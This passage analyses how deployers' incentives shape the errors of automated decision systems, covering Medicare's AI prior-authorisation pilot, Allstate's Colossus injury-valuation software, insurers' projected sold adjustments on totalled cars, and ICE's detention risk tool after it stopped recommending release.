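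The audits behind those scores are more promising, because an auditor can re-examine a denial that nobody challenged. CMS says it will regularly check vendors' decisions against the coverage rules, and can withhold payments from a vendor or remove it from the pilot. The risk of losing several years' income could outweigh $1,050 per case if vendors expect auditors to find their wrongful denials and CMS to act on them. CMS can therefore remove the incentive through audits and penalties, but the payment formula alone doesn't remove it.

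In July 2026, CMS planned to add a further protection, an exemption for doctors who had made at least ten requests and had at least 90 percent of them approved. A vendor can't earn anything by denying care to an exempt doctor's patients, but its decisions determine which doctors qualify. A doctor who has made ten requests becomes exempt if the vendor approves nine of them, but stays under review if it approves eight. A vendor that wanted to deny valid claims would therefore have a reason to keep her under review, whereas an honest vendor would want to stop paying for reviews that almost never find a problem.

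### Evidence from the first months

Much of the evidence about vendors' behavior comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the payment design, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF released in September.

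According to EFF, two vendors denied more than 20,000 advance requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Under the payment formula, those approvals earned it nothing. The difference shows how much a vendor's technical limits can affect which errors it makes, whatever its financial incentives. An unfinished system that approves everything will wrongly approve some requests but can't wrongly deny any.

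PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved on first submission, and 84 percent after physician review at Cohere. Out of every 100 requests, about 38 failed at first, and physicians later approved about 22 of those.

If Cohere's physicians approved these 22 before the company issued any denial, human review was overriding more than half of the initial negative results. If the requesting doctors had to resubmit or argue their case, Cohere could have earned a payment on each of the 22 if the doctor had given up. The published figures don't show which happened, and they cover only a short period in one state. Brian Covino, Cohere's chief medical officer, expects approval rates to rise as doctors become familiar with the paperwork. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online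 Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* describes the company's online system favorably.

There is stronger evidence of delays. One status report mentions a request that had waited 83 days for an answer. CMS had told members of Congress that, in its initial data, vendors took between one and about three days to decide. In October, EFF released letters that CMS had sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes these complaints and replies:

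| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal still wasn't working after an extended deadline | None released |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said the problems were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
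| Virtix (Washington) | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and some "denial patterns" raised questions | None released |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. It later required a plan from Virtix too, for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). CMS was therefore willing to confront its vendors, at least over late decisions.

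Most of these complaints concern delays, which the payment formula doesn't reward. A vendor gets no payment for a request it never answers. Slow vendors may save money on staff, but a backlog is more likely to come from poor preparation than from a plan to profit. The letter to Virtix is more relevant because it questions the company's denials, which Virtix does gain from. But CMS was raising a concern and asking for an explanation, and hadn't found that the company was denying valid requests, let alone doing so on purpose.

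Hospitals in Washington, Virtix's state, have given the most detailed account of the effects on patients. In the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's medical system said in April that answers to approval requests were taking an average of 15 to 20 days, up from one to three days before the pilot. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. The Washington State Hospital Association found that procedures hospitals used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks to get approval.

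The report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain. Virtix denied his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. During the wait he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. Virtix would lose any payment for the denial because it was reversed, but Edgerly had already spent those weeks in pain.

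These findings come from a critic of the pilot and from hospitals that earn money by providing the treatments. The association surveyed only three hospital systems, with 16 locations in total. It is also unclear what the "before" figures measure, since traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval. Even so, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary whose department runs the pilot, called the delays "unacceptable" when Senator Maria Cantwell questioned him, according to her office's *In Letter to RFK Jr., Cantwell Demands Changes*.

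### Why a high denial rate isn't proof

Virtix's high denial rate doesn't establish that the company denied valid requests. Suppose two vendors in different states each receive 1,000 requests. In the first state, 500 requests break the coverage rules, and the vendor denies exactly those. Its denial rate is 50 percent, and it has made no mistakes. In the second state, 50 requests break the rules, but the vendor denies 150, of which 110 are valid. Its denial rate is 15 percent, but nearly three quarters of its denials are wrong.

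CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so the share of invalid requests may be higher than in Medicare Advantage, where insurers review a much wider range of care. Doctors were also new to the process, and some probably sent incomplete files for patients who qualified. A count of denials can include requests that doctors later corrected and resubmitted.

Each state has only one vendor, so comparing Virtix with Cohere also means comparing doctors in Washington with doctors in Texas. Having both companies review the same files would separate differences between the vendors from differences between the doctors. A better test for profitable errors would be to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged denials, much as the Inspector General did with Medicare Advantage denials. The regional contractors could do this, since they already review Medicare claims and receive no share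 of the savings.

In a June 2026 letter to CMS published by the Office of Representative Suzan DelBene (2026), House Democrats complained that the agency had not released comprehensive data on the pilot. They asked for approval, appeal and overturn rates in each state, and the date CMS would publish its first audit. Two vendors, Humata and Cohere, referred questions about denial data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. If the audits have not sampled unchallenged denials, neither CMS nor its vendors would have examined the wrongful ones, and Medicare keeps about three quarters of the savings from each one.

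### The case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare gives doctors the opposite incentive. It pays them for each service, so they can earn more by ordering treatment a patient doesn't need. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, although she is highly critical of the pilot. Approving unnecessary surgery or injections can harm patients as well as waste money.

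Skin substitutes are the strongest example. By CMS's count, Medicare's annual spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Patients' needs are unlikely to have grown forty-fold in five years. The regional contractors had little chance of stopping such a surge by hand. GAO found in 2016 that they and other reviewers manually checked less than 1 percent of Medicare claims. Checking requests in advance can stop a doubtful payment before Medicare makes it, and software might make such checks affordable.

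Paying vendors from savings gives them more reason to look hard for waste than a flat fee would, and CMS doesn't have to pay WISeR's vendors if they don't find any. But the agency could reward accurate approvals as well as accurate denials. For example, it could pay a fixed fee for each review and add a bonus when independent auditors agree with the vendor's decisions of either kind. The vendor would then have a reason to find invalid requests but no reason to deny valid ones.

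The pilot's savings will be hard to measure. CMS also sharply cut the price it pays for skin substitutes starting in January 2026, so spending on them should fall even without WISeR. Several analyses cited by the Medicare Policy Initiative suggest the pilot's overall effect may be modest, partly because the selected services account for a small share of Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' care.

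### The pilot in Congress

In May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and didn't change anyone's coverage. GAO replied that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors, and that their technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare refuses. GAO was deciding a procedural question. It made no finding that vendors had wrongly denied care, and said the pilot's eventual effect on coverage decisions was unclear.

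The decision gave opponents a faster way to seek repeal, and Democrats introduced resolutions in both chambers that month. On July 16, the Senate rejected the attempt by 46 votes to 50. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Some Republicans had also opposed the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

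That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the money, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. CMS has said it may add more vendors, regions and services. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulance transport and cancer treatment as possible additions. Patients who need such urgent care may not have time to wait for a second review, so a wrongful denial would be more likely to harm them before anyone challenged it.

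## Software that values injury and car claims: Colossus and the projected sold adjustment

In the health-care cases, a patient either gets coverage or doesn't. Car insurers also use software to work out how much to pay on claims they accept. An error here is the difference between the software's figure and what the claim is worth. A figure that is too low saves the insurer money, as a false positive does in a system that flags claims. The customer may find an underpayment harder to notice, because she gets a check instead of a refusal she could appeal.

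Allstate used the program Colossus to guide its offers to people injured in car accidents. Progressive values wrecked cars with software that subtracts a "projected sold adjustment" from the prices of similar cars. State Farm has used a similar deduction. Much of the argument over these programs is about which past settlements or sales went into their data.

### How Colossus prices an injury

*Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), written for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, describes Colossus in detail. Mark Romano had been Allstate's top Colossus expert. Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) was the vendor at the time.

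An adjuster, the employee who handles a claim, enters the claimant's injuries, treatment and prognosis into Colossus. The software has about 600 injury codes, each worth a number of severity points. The insurer sets a dollar value per point for each region, and Colossus uses it to turn the points into a recommended settlement range. The bottom of the range is usually 20 percent below the top. If a neck injury scores 100 points and each point is worth $100, the adjuster sees a range of $8,000 to $10,000.

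Insurers call the process of setting these values "tuning". A new customer's experienced adjusters first agree on the value of some hypothetical claims. The insurer then runs a sample of settled claims through the software and compares the recommendations with what it paid. It may repeat this comparison every year or less often, usually aiming to make the top of the recommended range equal to its settlements. CSC helped with the analysis, but insurers signed an agreement that they were responsible for the tuning decisions.

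Pain has no market price, so past settlements are a sensible basis for valuing it. Software can also make offers more consistent, since two adjusters may value the same injury very differently. But the offers will be fair only if the sample of past settlements is fair.

### Leaving costly settlements out of the sample

Before tuning, the insurer "scrubs" the sample by removing claims it considers unrepresentative. Suppose the sample contains ten neck injuries of 100 points each. Nine settled for $8,000 each, and a jury awarded $28,000 for the tenth. The average is $10,000, or $100 per point. If the insurer removes the jury award, the average falls to $8,000, or $80 per point, and every later offer that uses this value is 20 percent lower.

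Insurers can have good reasons to remove a claim from the sample. A payment that reached the policy's maximum, for example, may not show what the injury was worth. Romano and Hunter say that some insurers exclude jury awards to lower the software's recommendations, and argue that a jury's verdict is the best evidence of a claim's value. Claims that reach a jury are probably unusual, though, so a sample with too many of them could push offers too high.

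Even a rule that appears balanced can lower the average settlement. Romano and Hunter describe one that removes settlements more than 50 percent above or below the software's recommendation. For a recommendation of $10,000, it removes settlements under $5,000 or over $15,000. A settlement can't be less than zero, so it can be at most $10,000 below the recommendation, but it can be $50,000 or more above. Removing a few very large settlements can therefore lower the average by more than removing the small ones raises it.

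Repeated tuning can make offers fall further. Suppose adjusters must settle claims for between $8,000 and $10,000, and the average settlement is $9,000. If the insurer makes $9,000 the new top of the range and adjusters still settle for 10% below the top on average, the average settlement will fall to $8,100. After three rounds of tuning, the top will be $7,290. Claimants who hold out for more could stop the decline, but only if the insurer keeps their settlements in the sample.

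An insurer can also lower offers through what its adjusters enter, without changing the tuning. An adjuster might record a herniated disc as a less serious soft-tissue injury, or a continuing complaint as resolved. Finding the claimant 10 percent to blame for the accident cuts a $10,000 recommendation to $9,000.

### Was the lower figure an error?

The best evidence about insurers' motives comes from a class action against CSC, Allstate and other companies, which ended in a settlement in 2009. Romano and Hunter quote a CSC director who testified that several customers had saved 19 to 19.8 percent on average. An earlier owner of Colossus had projected that Allstate would save about $308 million. Allstate told managers in a memo that Colossus was "tuned about 20% less" than the average settlement in its regions.

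The memo is strong evidence that somebody chose to lower offers, and by how much, but it doesn't show that the lower offers were wrong. If Allstate had been overpaying by a quarter, a 20 percent cut would have brought its payments to the right level. But Romano and Hunter quote no document in which Allstate measured any overpayment before making the cut. Without such a measurement, the company couldn't have known whether the cut would make its offers more or less accurate.

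According to a paper by ISO, a rival vendor, savings from Colossus started at about 20 percent but fell to between 1 and 7 percent at most companies because adjusters learned which answers produced the settlement they wanted. ISO had a reason to play down the savings, since it was promoting its own product, which recorded repeated attempts to get a higher figure and could alert a supervisor.

### The examination that ended in 2010

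State insurance regulators, working through their national association, the NAIC, spent 18 months examining Allstate's use of Colossus. They found that the company had not tuned the software consistently across its regions, according to the New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims* (2010). Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, which were to spend it on training examiners. James Wrynn, New York's insurance superintendent, said, "we found no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims." According to Claims Journal, Allstate said the review had confirmed that such technology made claims handling more objective and efficient.

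Allstate also promised to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, and to follow a uniform method when choosing the claims used to tune it. It agreed not to require adjusters to base settlements solely on the software's figure, or to reward them for settling close to it.

Inconsistent tuning is a different problem from underpayment. Suppose an injury is worth $10,000 everywhere. If one region offers $9,000 and another $11,000, the tuning is inconsistent, but the average offer is right. If every region offers $8,000, the tuning is consistent, but every claimant is underpaid by $2,000. A uniform method for choosing claims would fix the inconsistency, but it could apply the same skewed selection everywhere.

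Romano and Hunter call the examination flawed. They object that the agreement doesn't mention any review of what adjusters entered into Colossus, and that its limits on incentives don't cover senior managers. Romano says his pay at Allstate depended partly on the size of claim payments. The examiners visited field offices and interviewed adjusters, but never contacted him.

In a letter to regulators, the Consumer Federation of America (2014) added that tuning is cumulative, so better sampling after 2010 wouldn't remove the effects of earlier choices; only starting again with a fresh benchmark would. The federation also pointed out that Colossus had no adjustment for inflation. With inflation of 3 percent a year, an offer based on five-year-old values would be worth about 14 percent less in real terms. An insurer could save that money by putting off the next tuning.

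The regulators could compare Allstate's regions and question its staff, but they didn't say in their announcement what standard they used to look for underpayment. If they compared new payments with Allstate's own earlier ones, they would have missed a cut made several years earlier. Romano knew how the company tuned the software and what its managers wanted. In his report, he explains how an insurer can lower offers, but he doesn't measure how far Allstate's payments fell short in a sample of real claims. He also relied partly on documents from a lawsuit against the industry, and wrote the report for a group campaigning for tighter regulation.

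Both accounts could therefore be accurate. Allstate may have cut its offers by 20 percent without paying less than claims were worth. Independent adjusters could have tested this by valuing a random sample of settled claims without seeing the Colossus figure or Allstate's payment.

### The projected sold adjustment

A car's value is easier to check than an injury's, because similar cars are on sale. When a car is too badly damaged to be worth repairing, the insurer owes the owner the car's "actual cash value", which generally means the price a willing buyer would have paid before the crash. Progressive's vendor, Mitchell International, looks for comparable cars nearby. If those cars are still for sale, Mitchell's software lowers their list prices by the projected sold adjustment, on the theory that buyers negotiate. It also adjusts for differences such as mileage and equipment.

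Suppose three otherwise identical cars have list prices of $9,600, $10,000 and $10,400. Their average is $10,000, and a 6 percent deduction lowers it to $9,400. The owner can replace her car for that amount if buyers typically negotiate 6 percent off, but she is $600 short if they pay the list price.

The deduction has a reasonable basis if cars sell for less than their list prices, because an insurer that used list prices would overpay. Court News Ohio's *Did Vehicle Owners Establish Common Issue to File Class-Action Lawsuit Against Insurer?* (2026) reports that Mitchell compares list prices with sale prices in data from an automotive research company, and that Progressive says the results are mostly very accurate. One woman who sued Progressive in Illinois testified that she thought it was acceptable to adjust for negotiation (Insurance Business' *Progressive escapes class action over total-loss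 vehicle valuation method*).

Critics argue that online comparison shopping has forced dealers to advertise the price they expect to get. Jessica Clippinger, a customer who sued State Farm, makes this argument in the Sixth Circuit case *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co.* (2026). The case is about State Farm's "typical negotiation adjustment", a deduction that came from another vendor, Audatex. She also alleges that the data overstated how many cars sell for less than advertised, and her lawyers wrote of "data manipulation and deletion". An expert said that Audatex would not apply the deduction to dealers who refuse to haggle, but there was some evidence that it sometimes did.

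Leaving out cars that sold at full price would inflate such a deduction. Suppose that out of 100 cars, 60 sell at list price and 40 sell for $1,000 less. The average discount is $400, but deleting the 60 full-price sales raises it to $1,000, even though every remaining record is genuine. A deletion could be innocent, for example if a database had filled in missing sale prices with list prices, so an auditor would need to see the deleted records and the reasons for removing them.

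### Why 90,000 customers couldn't sue together

Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan was a total loss after an accident in May 2019. Audatex found four comparable vans advertised for $15,800 to $18,803 and reduced each price by about 5 percent ($790 to $940). After other adjustments, it valued her van at $14,490, and she accepted that amount.

After she sued, State Farm used a clause in her policy that sends disputes over value to three appraisers. The company's appraiser valued the van at $14,432, hers at $17,756.69 and a third at $18,476.13. Her appraiser then accepted the third figure, which made it binding, and State Farm paid her over $4,000 more.

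A district court allowed her to represent about 90,000 State Farm customers in Tennessee. If a jury found the deduction unjustified, the court planned to recalculate each payment without it. On April 24, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the district court's decision by ten votes to seven.

Under federal rules, a group can sue for damages only if the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. The majority assumed that one shared question was whether the deduction reflected the used-car market. But State Farm had promised each customer the value of her own car. Audatex might have overvalued a particular car for some other reason, so its owner received the full value despite a faulty deduction. The majority held that State Farm had a right to present such evidence for each of the 90,000 cars. In Clippinger's case, it could have pointed to its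 own appraiser's figure, which was $58 less than it had originally paid her.

Judge Julia Smith Gibbons, writing for the seven dissenters, replied that Clippinger accepted the rest of the Audatex calculation, so if the deduction was baseless, removing it would give the right amount. She argued that an unrelated increase elsewhere couldn't make up for the deduction, because the customer would have been entitled to that increase anyway. She also noted that State Farm had conceded that the majority's approach could block a group lawsuit even if an insurer chose its valuations by throwing darts.

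The disagreement is partly about what an average can prove. The three appraisals of one van differed by about $4,000, more than four times the deduction, so a single appraisal can't reliably show whether a 5 percent deduction was fair. Random errors largely cancel out when averaged over many cars. If individual appraisals have a standard deviation of $2,000 around the true value, the average error across 400 cars would almost always be within about $200 of zero, and a consistent underpayment of $850 would stand out. But the average wouldn't show which of the 400 owners were paid less than their cars were worth, and the majority held that the contract required an answer for each owner.

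Few customers have much to gain by suing alone. Under State Farm's policy, each side pays for its own appraiser and half the cost of a third. If each appraiser charges $400, an owner spends $600 trying to recover an $850 deduction, and she may lose. The same deduction from 90,000 payments saves the insurer $76.5 million.

Judge John Bush, who agreed with the majority, warned that a group lawsuit could raise premiums for customers who had never objected to their valuations. Premiums might rise, but customers' silence is weak evidence that their payments were fair, because someone who doesn't know what similar cars sell for has little reason to object.

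Paying the lead plaintiff's claim can also end a class action for everyone else. An Ohio appeals court dismissed an entire proposed class action against Farmers Insurance because a binding appraisal had already settled the lead plaintiff's claim, according to Insurance Business' *Ohio court rules Farmers Insurance appraisal clause kills total-loss class action*. State Farm also argued that its extra payment to Clippinger ended her case, but the district court disagreed.

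### Where group claims have succeeded

Five other federal appeals courts had already rejected class actions over car valuations. The Fifth Circuit did so in 2023 in a related case involving the insurer USAA, and the Third, Fourth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits followed in 2025 in cases against Progressive. Customers in the Third Circuit case said that Progressive "thumbs the scale" by using the deduction, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Judge Michael Daly Hawkins wrote for a divided Ninth Circuit that the deduction's "mere existence is not common evidence of liability" unless something prohibited it (Bloomberg Government's *Progressive Beats Class Action Bid in Auto Undervaluation Suit* (2025)). In September 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey also refused to allow a class action over GEICO's payments for wrecked cars (Simpson's *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New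 Jersey* (2026)). The appeals courts decided whether customers could sue together, not whether the deductions matched real sale prices.

Customers have done better where state law forbids the deduction itself. A Washington regulation prohibits negotiation adjustments, so in 2024 the Ninth Circuit let State Farm customers there sue as a group. Each customer's loss was the amount of the deduction, so no one had to value the cars again.

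In Arkansas, a federal court let a group challenge State Farm's deduction at trial. In June 2025, the jury found that the company had broken its contract with every member and set damages at the amount of the deduction. The judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in March 2026. The trial showed that a court could handle such a case, although the Sixth Circuit's majority would say that the trial denied State Farm the chance to defend individual payments.

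Progressive agreed in 2024 to pay $48 million to settle with 93,000 New York customers, who alleged that the deduction had caused underpayments of 6.5 percent. After legal fees and other costs, the customers were due an average of about $335 each, according to Insurance Journal. Progressive denied wrongdoing and argued that the state's insurance department had approved the software. The two sides settled less than a month before trial, so no jury evaluated the data.

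In Ohio, a state appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Progressive customers could sue together (Sellers, *Class action challenges Progressive over total-loss vehicle pricing*). The customers say the deduction is arbitrary and has no factual basis (Fagnilli (2025), *Ohio Appeals Court Affirms Class Certification*). Progressive appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, which scheduled arguments for June 10, 2026. A car dealership supporting the customers argues that Ohio's rules allow insurers to use database methods only when they can't use the prices of comparable cars. If the court accepts that argument, customers could challenge the deduction as a group without proving what each car was worth, as in Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Davenport v. Progressive Direct Insurance Co* (2026) lists the case as pending.

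## The US immigration detention tool that stopped recommending release

Unlike insurers, which gain money from their errors, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) loses money when it wrongly detains someone, because it has to pay for the bed. But it may gain politically and institutionally, because it can carry out a policy of detaining more people while presenting each detention as the result of an individual risk assessment. ICE makes these assessments with software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which could recommend release until ICE removed that option in June 2017.

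### What the tool scored

ICE arrests people the government wants to deport and decides within about 48 hours whether to hold them while the immigration courts hear their cases. The law requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain criminal convictions. It can release others, with or without a bond, if they satisfy an officer that they aren't dangerous and will probably attend their hearings.

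The RCA, which ICE launched nationally in January 2013, was supposed to guide these decisions. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains that the tool combines database records with answers from an interview. It checks whether detention is mandatory and whether the person has a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness. It then rates her danger to the public and her flight risk as low, medium or high. The danger rating depends on the number, severity and dates of any offences. The flight rating originally took account of family ties, a stable address, permission to work and whether she had a lawyer.

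The software turned the two ratings into one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, let a supervisor decide, or release. It originally recommended release for people rated low on both scales. An officer then agreed with the recommendation or explained why not, and a supervisor made the final decision. A flag here is a recommendation to detain without bond, and it is a false positive if the person would have attended their hearings and harmed nobody.

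Supporters hoped the tool would reduce unnecessary detention, but many officers wanted to detain more people than it recommended. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, counted 19 versions of the software between 2012 and 2016, and argue that officials kept editing it to reduce officers' disagreement with its recommendations. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, found that some edits reclassified people from low to moderate danger by changing the scores for certain offences and the cut-offs between risk levels. They asked for the data behind the risk factors and their weights, but the government produced no document showing where these came from. If disagreement fell, the software may have improved, or the edits may only have brought its recommendations closer to the decisions of the officers it was meant to restrain.

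### How two of the four options disappeared

Koulish and Evans date the two main changes to February 2015, under President Obama, and June 2017, under President Trump.

| Period | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|
| January 2013 to February 2015 | Detain without bond, allow bond, let a supervisor decide, release |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | Detain without bond, let a supervisor decide, release |
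| From June 2017 | Detain without bond, let a supervisor decide |

ICE admits that it removed "release" from the tool's recommendations in 2017. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), it said it did this to bring its processes into line with Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke told Vice that officers always make the final decision and that the tool could still give advice on bond (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*). His comment about bond conflicts with Koulish and Evans's account of the 2015 change.

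Like claims software that can never return "pay", the edited RCA could err only toward detention unless a supervisor stepped in. ICE could make the edit without finding that anyone had become more dangerous. The software could rate someone low on both scales and still recommend detaining her. By the threshold rule, recommending detention however small the risk treats a wrongful detention as harmless.

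The 2017 edit may also have changed the risk scores. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the groups that later sued ICE say the edit also made the tool classify longstanding US residents as high risks. This would be harder to notice than a missing release option, because the output would still look like an ordinary risk rating.

### What ICE stood to gain

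Evans and Koulish cite a 2018 estimate that detention cost $208 per person per night. At that price, holding someone unnecessarily for 30 days costs $6,240. But ICE spends money that Congress gives it for detention, so it doesn't profit from leaving a bed empty. From 2009 to 2017, Congress also required ICE to maintain a minimum number of beds, 34,000 in the final year. The law didn't require ICE to fill the beds, but it may have encouraged the agency to do so.

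Officers also have personal reasons to prefer detention. The public may blame them if someone they release commits a serious crime, but nobody can observe whether a person they detained would have done any harm. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers will become more punitive if their superiors punish mistaken releases more harshly than mistaken detentions. A software recommendation may also make the decision feel less like the officer's own, which experiments on delegation have tested.

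The rules call for an individual decision in each case where detention isn't mandatory, and the government didn't argue in court that a blanket refusal to release people would be lawful. Assessing every detainee individually, even with a tool that could never recommend release, was legally useful to the agency because it made the process look more like what the law required.

### What happened when the option vanished

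ICE changed the software on a single day, June 5, 2017, which made it possible to measure the effect. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared release rates just before and just after that date using a regression discontinuity in time. This method estimates the trend on each side of a date and measures any sudden jump between the two.

Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. On the day the tool stopped recommending release, ICE also made it refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers disagreed with those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

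After the tool stopped recommending release, roughly five of every 100 people stayed in detention who would have gone free under the old version. If officers had been judging each case on its facts, the change should have made little difference, because the people they were assessing hadn't changed.

Before the change, officers overrode the software's release recommendations well over half the time, but almost never overrode its detention recommendations. Hausman contrasts this with a study of criminal bail in which judges overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers may behave differently because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. The tool could restrain officers only when they accepted a release recommendation, and after June 2017 it stopped making them.

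The design rules out gradual change as an explanation. Trump signed the executive order in January, more than four months before the software changed. Growing political pressure or a slow shift in whom ICE arrested would have reduced releases over weeks or months rather than overnight.

Hausman couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the new flight-risk scores and how much from the new recommendations, because both changed on the same day. If managers had also told staff that day to release fewer people, that instruction would have produced the same sudden change. The study also doesn't measure how many of the additional detainees would have fled or committed crimes, so it doesn't give the number of false positives. ICE could argue that it had previously released too many people, but that argument is weakest for people whom its own software still rated low on both scales.

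### When a flag is only a pretext

A pretextual flag is a system output that someone gives as the reason for an action they had already decided to take for other reasons. To identify one, it helps to ask whether the deployer would have taken the action without the flag and whether the flag changes when the facts do.

An auditor could test whether the flag affects officers' decisions by hiding it in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when officers saw it. Records might also show that officers had decided before they ran the software. To test whether the flag depends on the facts, the auditor could rerun real files with altered details. If deleting a conviction and adding a permanent address never changes the flag, it isn't evidence about the person.

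After June 2017, facts more favorable to a person could at most change the RCA's recommendation from detention to referral to a supervisor. More than nine in ten people also receive the same recommendation, so it provides little information about any one of them. The tool therefore does badly on the question about facts.

Whether ICE would have acted without the tool's recommendation depends on who was deciding. Its managers had already chosen to increase detention for policy reasons, so for them the recommendation was a pretext. But it influenced many officers' decisions, because releases fell by half when it changed. In New York, however, Koulish and Evans found that officers had begun disagreeing with the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before ICE removed "release", so the edit seems partly to have formalised what officers there were already doing.

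ICE didn't show the tool's recommendation to the people it detained. They received a form stating only that ICE had decided to detain them, a lawyer in the New York case told The Intercept. Immigration judges, who can review detention later, didn't see the recommendation either, according to Evans and Koulish. It mainly gave ICE staff a reason to detain. In federal court, government lawyers later cited the use of the tool as part of their evidence that officers decided each case individually.

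A flag that responds to facts can still become a pretext, as an example from policing shows. Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts officers when it detects a sound like gunfire. In 2021, the city's Inspector General examined about 50,000 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1 percent of them, and records linked 2.1 percent to an investigatory stop. An alert that leads to no evidence isn't necessarily false, since a shooter can leave before the police arrive. The police department also said the system had detected shootings that nobody reported.

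But the Inspector General also found officers citing an area's history of frequent alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or patting them down. That reason would apply to everyone on the street, whatever they were doing and whether or not anyone had just fired a gun. Chicago switched the system off in September 2024.

### The New York case

In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for records of the RCA changes, and in December it sued to get them. In February 2020, the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders used the data to bring a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, alleging that ICE's New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody.

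Hausman analysed the data for the plaintiffs several years before he published his study. The table gives his results as reported in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020). The last column comes from a later ruling described by Newsday.

| New York decisions | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 | March 2022 to February 2025 |
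|---|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% | 0.8% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Low on both risks: released | 40% | 3% | not given |
| Low on both risks: bond set | 7% | 1% | not given |
| Low on both risks: detained without bond | 53% | 96% | not given |

These figures show final decisions by ICE staff, although The Intercept described those for low-risk people as the algorithm's recommendations. Even before the change, ICE detained more than half of the people its tool rated low-risk, so restoring the old software wouldn't by itself have limited detention to risky cases.

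ICE denied having a no-release policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, said officers reviewed each person individually. He pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year, or 85 percent, involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. He also cited a national rise in the number of released people who missed their hearings.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that ICE hadn't shown that either factor changed sharply around 2017. Arrests of people with no criminal record had increased. The figures for low-risk people also weaken ICE's explanation, because they compare people who got the same ratings from the tool. If ICE had made the scoring harsher in 2017, as the plaintiffs claimed, anyone who still got two low ratings should have been an even stronger candidate for release.

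The plaintiffs also cited the fact that immigration judges released about 40 percent of detainees on bond after a full hearing, which suggests that many detentions were mistakes. Like an overturn rate on appeal, this figure doesn't directly measure how many of ICE's first decisions were wrong. A judge hears evidence that the arresting officer may not have had, and people can wait weeks or months for a hearing. A blanket detention policy will also be right about some people. For example, an immigration judge cited a history of drink-driving in denying bond to one of the two men who brought the case.

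On March 31, 2020, Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop using stricter release practices than those it had used before June 6, 2017. He wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". The ruling was preliminary, based on his conclusion that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove the policy existed. The order covered officers' practices and didn't require ICE to change the software.

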